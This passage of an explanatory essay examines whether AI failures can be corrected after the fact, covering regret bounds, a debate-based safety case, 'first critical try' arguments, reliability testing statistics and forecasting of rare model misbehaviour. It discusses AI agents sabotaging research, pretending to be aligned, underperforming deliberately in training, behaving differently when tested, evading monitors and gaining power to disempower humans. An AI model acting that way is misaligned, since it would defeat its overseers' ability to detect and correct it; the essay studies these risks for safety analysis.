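Christiano wanted to work on the low-stakes part first because it is easier to define. Developers don't have to foresee every difficult situation, since they can train the system on the ones that come up. They will still face distribution shift, which means that the system meets situations unlike those in its training or tests. But a system that does badly for a while after such a shift can learn from the new data, and in a low-stakes setting the mistakes it makes while learning do little total harm. The main difficulty left is finding a good objective, a way of scoring decisions that rewards what people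 really want. Preventing catastrophes takes more than a good objective, and researchers have tried adversarial training and formal verification to do it.

### A limit on the total loss

Christiano also gave the low-stakes goal a mathematical form. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, one after another. At decision *t* it produces some output *y*. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs *y* now and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The harm done by choosing *y* over a better output *y*′ is *U*ₜ(*y*′) − *U*ₜ(*y*), and ρ (rho) is the largest that this difference can be for any decision. The delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of a given one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within

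O(ρ × *k* × √*T*).

The O means "up to a constant factor". Researchers call a limit like this a regret bound.

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting itself as data arrive. Large adjustments correct an early error quickly, but they make the system react to noise. If each adjustment has size η, the loss from starting out wrong is proportional to 1/η and the loss from noise is proportional to η*T*. The two balance when η is 1/√*T*, and both are then proportional to √*T*. The total loss therefore grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks.

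Mathematicians have proved this limit for convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl and downhill steps lead to the best solution. The error surfaces of neural networks don't have this shape, but Christiano expected, on heuristic grounds, that a similar limit would hold for them. The argument also assumes that developers can score every decision correctly, although the effects of some decisions take years to appear.

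Suppose the shop's system handles a million refund requests. Handling each one well is worth a dollar, a bad decision loses at most a dollar, and the delay is 100 decisions. If the constant factor is 1, the total loss is at most

$1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $100,000,

which is a tenth of the $1 million at stake. Over 100 million requests, the limit is $1 million out of $100 million, or 1%.

Now suppose the shop lets the system approve refunds of any size, so that one bad decision could lose $100,000. The worst decision the system can make determines ρ, however rarely the system makes it, so the limit for a million requests rises to $10 billion, 10,000 times the value of all the system's work. The statement is still true, but it stops being informative once a single decision can lose $10. Retraining after every decision would raise that threshold only to $1,000.

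With irreversible global harm, a single decision could destroy everything of value, so ρ equals the total at stake. The limit on the loss then reaches that total at the first decision. Using the system for longer doesn't help, because the average can improve only if people survive to retrain the system.

Speed can also turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, because *k* counts decisions. At the earlier guess of 10¹² consequential actions a year, AI systems worldwide would take about 19 billion in a week. If developers needed a week to notice a problem and retrain, small harms could add up to a disaster in that time.

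### A safety case built on low stakes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, base a detailed safety argument on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The danger they consider in detail is sabotage, such as faked experimental results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

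People may be unable to judge such an agent's work directly, so the company trains it through debate. One AI system breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judgment decides the outcome, and the designers choose the scoring so that honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The argument that the agent is safe then depends on four claims:

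1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε (epsilon), a slightly higher limit.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it, and ask how many bad actions, *Z*, the agent would need for successful sabotage. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so the agent takes ten bad actions on average. If errors are independent, sabotage that requires 100 bad actions has a chance of success below 10⁻⁶⁰, while sabotage that requires only one is almost certain to succeed.

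It is a large assumption that bad actions occur independently. An error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, enough to fill one entire run if they cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to plan across runs, but Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

Imperfect training also adds a term to Christiano's limit, which becomes O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ε′ is 1% in the original refund example, the term comes to $10,000 over a million requests and $1 million over 100 million. Beyond 100 million requests, it is the larger of the two terms. The limit on the average loss never falls below a cent per request, because the new term adds that much for every request.

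In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough for disaster. The third fails too, because retraining after the disaster would come too late. The developer would have to show in advance that the agent won't behave differently once deployed, for example because it only pretended to be aligned during training. The agent could propose many actions and have them filtered by debate before it carries one out. Buhl and colleagues think this might repair the third claim, but not fully the fourth.

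They expect that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could do the research needed to align later ones. Even the low-stakes argument isn't strong yet, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately underperforming during training.

### Many small steps

Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome. Christiano described a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people there couldn't understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still cause great harm through many small steps that no one recognised as mistakes.

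Retraining alone can't prevent this, because it corrects only the decisions that reviewers score badly. If reviewers like a decision that looks sensible but leaves people with slightly less control, retraining makes such decisions more common. Suppose each such decision removes 0.1% of people's remaining control. After 1,000 decisions, people have 37% of their original control, and after 5,000 they have less than 1%. Buhl and colleagues leave a similar gap, since the debate might not catch a research paper that is misleading but technically true.

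### The first critical try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligent AI will be high-stakes however gradually it arrives. Researchers can learn from weaker systems, they say, but the first time a system is able to kill everyone, its alignment already has to be good enough. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try".

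In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to space flight. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix faults from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and NASA lost it for good. In Christiano's terms, this single bad decision made the delay *k* infinite.

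Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, failed in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during 11 months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce those 11 months on Earth.

Yudkowsky thinks this problem is worse for tests of AI. People can safely experiment only on systems that can't kill everyone, and a system that reasons well will know that it can't. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity, just as you learn little about how someone would handle a billion dollars by lending them ten.

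Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, finds the phrase "first critical try" less alarming on its own. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since the drinker couldn't learn from fatal poisoning, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. So the argument depends on how likely failure is, and on whether researchers can learn enough from safer AI systems.

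Yudkowsky accepts that experiments on weaker systems are useful but thinks they will fall far short. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied in a comment on *Irretrievability* that work with weaker systems could substantially change the chance of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky gives it too little weight. The space probes show that careful preparation sometimes fails, but they can't settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky chose probes that had failed and they don't measure how far lessons from one AI system apply to the next.

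In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats "first" and "critical" as separate matters of degree. A try is less of a first if the system has already been tested realistically without being able to tell, and less critical if monitoring and backup safeguards are in place. But he expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. With two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

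### Testing ever larger bombs

AI companies release new models often, and many are only moderately better than the last. If capability keeps growing this way, each system will be close to one that people have already tested, which seems to make a disastrous surprise less likely. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He uses the example of the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might do it, testing one a tenth as large, then two-tenths, and so on, would not help.

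Suppose a bomb ignites the atmosphere only if it exceeds some unknown size, and there is a 10% chance that the largest planned bomb exceeds it. Building up to that bomb in ten steps carries the same 10% risk as testing it straight away, unless a smaller test gives some warning. Surviving the ninth test would show only that the ninth bomb did not exceed the threshold.

Tests are much more useful when engineers can compare the results with a theory. At an engineering firm where Byrnes used to work, colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not try it there first, so they modelled how it worked, tested it under heat and radiation, and checked whether the measurements matched the model. The component worked on its first flight. According to Byrnes, nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system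 will behave, or even a full description of what it should do. For example, a system that runs an innovative company would have to do things that no one has thought of yet.

Good theory can still leave large errors. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that the unpredicted part of the explosion in the Castle Bravo nuclear test had about 600 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The error didn't end the world because the true margin against igniting the atmosphere was far larger, but nobody knows the margin for AI.

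The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. A small bomb doesn't ignite a small patch of the atmosphere, but a weak AI system can attempt a small version of what people fear from a strong one. Marks has argued that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study and fix the problem. Gradual progress therefore produces warnings, but they are enough only if remedies that work on clumsy deception also work on skilled deception.

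Byrnes makes the same point with a car. Engineers might make it 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, but at high speed in cold rain its reliability could be 10%, or zero. They could measure the first figure more precisely by running more laps on the track, but that wouldn't reveal the second. Small steps in deploying AI help most when some of them test it in new conditions while a failure is still survivable.

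### How airliners became reliable

The aviation industry could carry on after its many crashes and learn from them. In a review of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's study of airline safety, Downer (2017) reports 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, roughly one per million miles flown. At 100 miles an hour, that is about one per 10,000 flight hours. British regulators later derived Concorde's limits from an accident rate a hundred times lower.

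John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubts that engineers could have predicted such reliability from tests and calculations. Every test differs from real use in some way, and engineers can't be certain that the differences don't matter. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2023) argues that undetectable errors can therefore survive even the most rigorous assessment, and that near-perfect reliability ought to be impossible. Yet jetliners seem to have achieved it. Li's *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability* summarises Downer's explanation as a cycle in which engineers collect faults from real use, study them and refine the design.

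The first case in Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in 1988. Many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up, which the designers had not allowed for in their assumptions about how the fuselage would tear. One crew member died. Airlines and regulators then changed how they inspected ageing aircraft, which helped to protect every similar aircraft still flying.

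This cycle works only if someone can still learn after a failure and the design stays similar long enough for the lessons to apply. Irreversible global harm rules out the first condition, and AI development weakens the second. Kokotajlo points out that a new model usually combines many changes that its developers tried separately and on a small scale. Years of safe use of one model would then be weaker evidence about its successor than years of flying a 737 are about a slightly modified version.

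Near misses are a partial solution. As airlines became safer, accidents grew too rare for them to learn much from, and Downer's LSE review describes close calls as a valuable substitute. AI developers could learn from near misses too. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes prioritising safeguards that let developers catch and fix a misaligned model, as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers could then learn from each model they caught without suffering a catastrophe. But people can learn from a near miss only if they notice it, and a safeguard that works on today's models must keep working on models that are better at getting round it. Otherwise developers, like Viking's engineers, would have a means of correction that fails when they need it.

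### How much would have to go wrong?

The case for treating advanced AI as high-stakes is strongest if a single system could take over the world. According to Lawfare's December 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares, it is an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Catastrophe might require many systems to fail, or one system to succeed at many steps while people try to stop it.

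Carlsmith separates the possibilities by asking when AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. There are four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents try together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and limit their ability to coordinate |
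| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power separately within a short time | Difficult, because the agents don't need to communicate |
| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power separately over a longer time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no agent ever has a unilateral advantage, and that this may be possible if power stays widely distributed. In that case there would be no first critical try of the kind Yudkowsky describes. But a company might need a superhuman AI system to defend its computers against a superhuman AI hacker. The more the world depends on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, the more damage they could do if they turned against people together.

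The timing of failures matters more than the number of agents. If two agents escape from their developers six months apart, people can deal with the first before the second becomes a problem. If the escapes are a few days apart, people may not have time. If global harm would require many failures, that requirement protects people only while they can correct failures faster than new ones occur. A war or natural disaster could give many agents a reason to act in the same week.

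The same condition applies to gradual progress. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* divides history into a time when people can observe failures and learn from them, and a later time when failure kills the observers. A gradual transition doesn't remove that difference. In Christiano's terms, ρ can rise a little with each new model and still end up equal to everything. But slow growth gives people more chances to stop, or to reduce a system's capabilities, before that point.

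### Could institutions absorb the failures?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to be able to correct AI failures much as they have corrected those of earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that organisations won't let an AI system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

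Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Waymo, which introduced its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety, with Cruise, which moved faster and had worse results. Cruise lost its licence and was set to close in 2025. Its failures hurt people and damaged the company, but the rest of the industry could learn from them.

Social media companies faced no such correction, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out. People can easily tell when a car has crashed and which company made it, while researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Institutions are therefore good at absorbing failures that are visible and have an obvious cause, which is not true of the small, unnoticed steps that worried Christiano.

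Requiring systems to perform well in less important jobs first works well against benign failures, in which a system is confused or incompetent, but less well against a system that behaves well until the stakes are high enough. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and that safeguards outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, would work whatever its motives. These measures help, but how much depends on how good the detection methods are, and the argument that organisations will be cautious can't show that.

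Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to setting such risks aside as a category. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance that came entirely from ignorance was still a good reason to keep measuring. Astronomers could also settle the question before the asteroid arrived, whereas a company might learn whether the risk from an AI system is real only by deploying it.

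The two sides agree more about what would make failures recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, through early-warning systems, incident reporting and stronger defences. These measures would reduce both the harm one decision can do and the time people need to correct it. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is less reassuring, because it explains why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

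## How much testing would prove a tiny failure rate?

A system that completes a thousand trials without a failure probably has a low failure rate, but the trials can't establish that the rate is zero. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per trial is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures, or 0.3% for a thousand trials.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance only 5%:

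(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass the test one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.6/*n*. One failure during the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/*n*.

The rule also works for failures per hour. To support the airliner budget of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. To support the highest rate in Russell's range, 10⁻⁸ a year, we would need 300 million years of observation without an extinction.

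Published safety tests of AI models are far smaller. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has 2,100 prompts. Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. The test can reveal common failures, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing. But a model that failed once in 10,000 requests would pass 95% of the time.

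### A million-year test

In 1993, two NASA engineers used similar arithmetic to argue that nobody could prove by testing that flight software was reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the airliner budget. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so a test that continues until the first failure takes a very long time, even with many units running at once:

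| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten. A single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate, since it could easily happen much earlier or later than average.

Software doesn't wear out as hardware does. It fails whenever it receives an input that triggers a fault, and its failures look random because nobody knows when those inputs will arrive. Butler and Finelli therefore converted the requirement into a failure probability per input. A program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the largest permitted probability is

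10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

Programmers usually fix a fault when they find one, so the program improves during testing. Perhaps they could measure how fast it improves and predict when it will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, but on 0.08% after its sixth. A curve fitted to the data shows the failure rate falling by a factor of about four with each bug removed.

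If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it by testing ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. The prediction also depends on a trend observed over six bugs continuing while the failure rate falls by another factor of more than 100 billion.

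In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explain why the last bugs take so long to find. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. The ones left are harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse bug, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

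### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what to expect from a program that has already run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it as results come in. To represent someone who knows almost nothing about the program, they chose a prior in which every failure rate λ from zero upwards is equally likely.

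A clean run makes high failure rates less plausible, and the updated probability density is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). At a given rate λ, the chance of surviving for a further time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging that chance over all possible rates gives

P(no failure for a further time *t*) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 10% chance of running for another 9,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion.

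This prior gives equal weight to every failure rate up to infinity, so the weights can't add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, so they also tried more informed priors. In one of their examples, someone can conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a program has a 50% chance of surviving a million more only if they already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

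In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the paper they had written about 20 years earlier and found its basic message still valid. Requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was allowed to fail once in ten million demands, while the limit for a proposed newer reactor was once in a billion.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴. Other people had read a fixed limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ into Littlewood and Strigini's original paper, but Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set one. The failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford, and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated testing,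 the main doubts become whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### Evidence about how the system was built

Engineers usually have evidence about a system beyond its test record. At Sizewell B, the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency originally had to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler, hardware-based backup system. Regulators accepted the new figure based on evidence about how engineers had built and checked the software. Extensive realistic tests supported it only after the reactor had its licence.

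*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses this case to introduce conservative Bayesian inference, a way of combining the two kinds of evidence. Experts can rarely give a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to make one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the software fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

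Before testing, the worst prior gives a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the software always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105.

Almost all of this comes from the expert's 1% doubt. A single success rules out software that always fails, and after 50 successes the worst-case probability falls to 0.000573. But more testing can never bring it below 0.0005, because the expert hasn't said how likely lower rates are.

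To go lower, the expert can add a probability that the software has no faults at all. Enough clean tests can then support any limit, however small. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the software has no faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it had any. After *n* clean trials, the worst-case probability of failure on the next one is about 0.04/*n*, which is about 25 times lower than the 1/*n* from Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed prior. Even so, reaching one in a billion would take about 40 million clean trials.

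Knowing the probability that a system has no faults is most useful when the system will be used for a long time. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of a critical computer system in a car. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year will make three billion trips in ten years. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per trip, the chance that the system never fails in that time is only 5%. But if there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, however many trips people make.

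Bertolino and Strigini think such claims are plausible only for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow type of failure that programmers can rule out. Large AI models are neither simple nor free of faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cover test records that include failures, because the AI in self-driving cars does fail. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method could reduce the testing of such cars to a feasible amount, but only if engineers are already fairly confident in the cars.

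A developer could claim only that a model has no flaw that would ever lead it to cause irreversible global harm. A limit of 10⁻⁸ a year allows a total risk of about one in a million over a century, so the developer would need to be 99.9999% sure of the claim, unless it could also show that a flawed model would rarely cause the harm.

A good record with earlier models wouldn't provide that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who has no evidence about a development method except that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. For that person, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99.9999% would take about a million safe models, all similar enough to the next one for the comparison to be fair.

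### Testing faster than real use

Butler and Finelli identified an exception to their own argument. If a system rarely receives inputs in use, and engineers can test each input quickly, they can simulate many years of use in a short time. Assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculated the expected time to the first failure for the same requirement as before:

| Inputs received in real use | Expected test time |
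|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They considered these figures optimistic because a slow system usually takes longer to process each input, and somebody also has to check each answer.

AI developers can also copy a model and run the copies in parallel. For Butler and Finelli, 10,000 test units meant 10,000 expensive flight computers, but an AI developer needs only enough computing power to run 10,000 copies of a model. If each copy completed one trial a minute, together they would finish three billion trials in about seven months. At an assumed one cent per trial, the testing would cost $30 million. If no trial failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be one in a billion trials.

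But AI systems could take far more actions than airliners fly hours. At the earlier guess of 10¹² consequential actions a year, a failure rate of one in a billion would allow 1,000 failures a year. Demonstrating the earlier figure of 10⁻²⁰ per action would take 3 × 10²⁰ trials, which at a cent each would cost more than 20,000 times the world's annual economic output. Even the looser figure of 10⁻¹⁴, which applies if only one action in a million is dangerous, would cost $3 trillion to demonstrate. Developers would need a way to learn about rare failures from fewer trials, such as importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the trials and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this.

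Tests can also reveal more if developers divide a task into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Suppose the task has four steps, and testers start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times. If it fails all 40 tests, they can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is below about 1 in 17,000, because the chances of completing each step multiply. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would only show, with the same confidence, that the chance is below 9%.

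The agent might try many times in real use, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, the same 40 tests show that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, the tests support that limit for only ten such attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, and the tests can't confirm this assumption.

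### What billions of clean trials would leave open

The rule of three applies to real use only if the tests match the operational profile. Kaur points out that if a model fails only in situations the tests leave out, no number of clean trials limits its failure rate in use, because those situations could make up almost all of its use. Kaur compared the prompts in two standard safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

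Developers could make tests more like ordinary use by replaying recorded conversations. But they have no recordings of situations in which a model could really have taken control from people, and a model may behave differently in a simulation if it detects that the simulation is a test.

The situations in the trials need to be independent. It doesn't matter that copies of the model share the same flaws, since the trials measure the failure rate of that one model. To produce billions of situations, developers would probably write a smaller number of templates and vary the details. Suppose each template produces 25 test cases, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, three billion trials then provide only as much information as 880 million independent ones. With 1,000 cases per template, the figure falls to 30 million.

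Someone also has to recognise the failures. People can't read three billion transcripts, so developers would need another program to judge them. If that program missed half of all failures at random, the upper limit would only double, to 6/*n*. But if it always missed one kind of failure, such as a subtle error planted in a research result, a clean record would provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs. Even one false alarm per 100,000 harmless trials would leave people with 30,000 cases to investigate, and a real failure might be among them.

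Even a simple decision can be hard to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, engineers must reconstruct what would have happened without braking to find out whether the car needed to brake. The paper also shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, engineers can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously.

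A test record, like a record of safe use, is weaker evidence once the system changes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that changing how many past observations a robot uses changes the system under test. Further training or access to a new tool could change an AI agent at least as much. Developers can repeat automated tests on each new version, which would cost $30 million each time in the earlier example, but they can't repeat years of real use. Salako and Muhammad describe work that applies evidence from an old version to a new one, but it relies on the assumption that the change improved the system.

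They also describe staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited use and expands it as the failure-free record grows. Like other gradual approaches, this protects against irreversible global harm only while a failure would still be survivable.

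## Can rare failures of language models be estimated in advance?

OpenAI can estimate how often a model will misbehave before releasing it by having the model continue old conversations. In tests on several releases, half of these forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But the method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Researchers have statistical methods for estimating much rarer failures, and they have checked some estimates as low as one in a billion on small models. Those checks involve events such as an unlikely word appearing in a reply, which is far easier to define and count than a global catastrophe.

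### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain hate speech, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks real replies in the same way and compares the two rates. The test cases match the operational profile much better than invented prompts do, as long as people use the new model roughly as they used the old one.

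Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others concern misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and software that outside developers had built on the models, so it covers little of the use in which a model acts on other systems.

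For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, the team publicly registered its forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. The team revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

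OpenAI had previously relied on a set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

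The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

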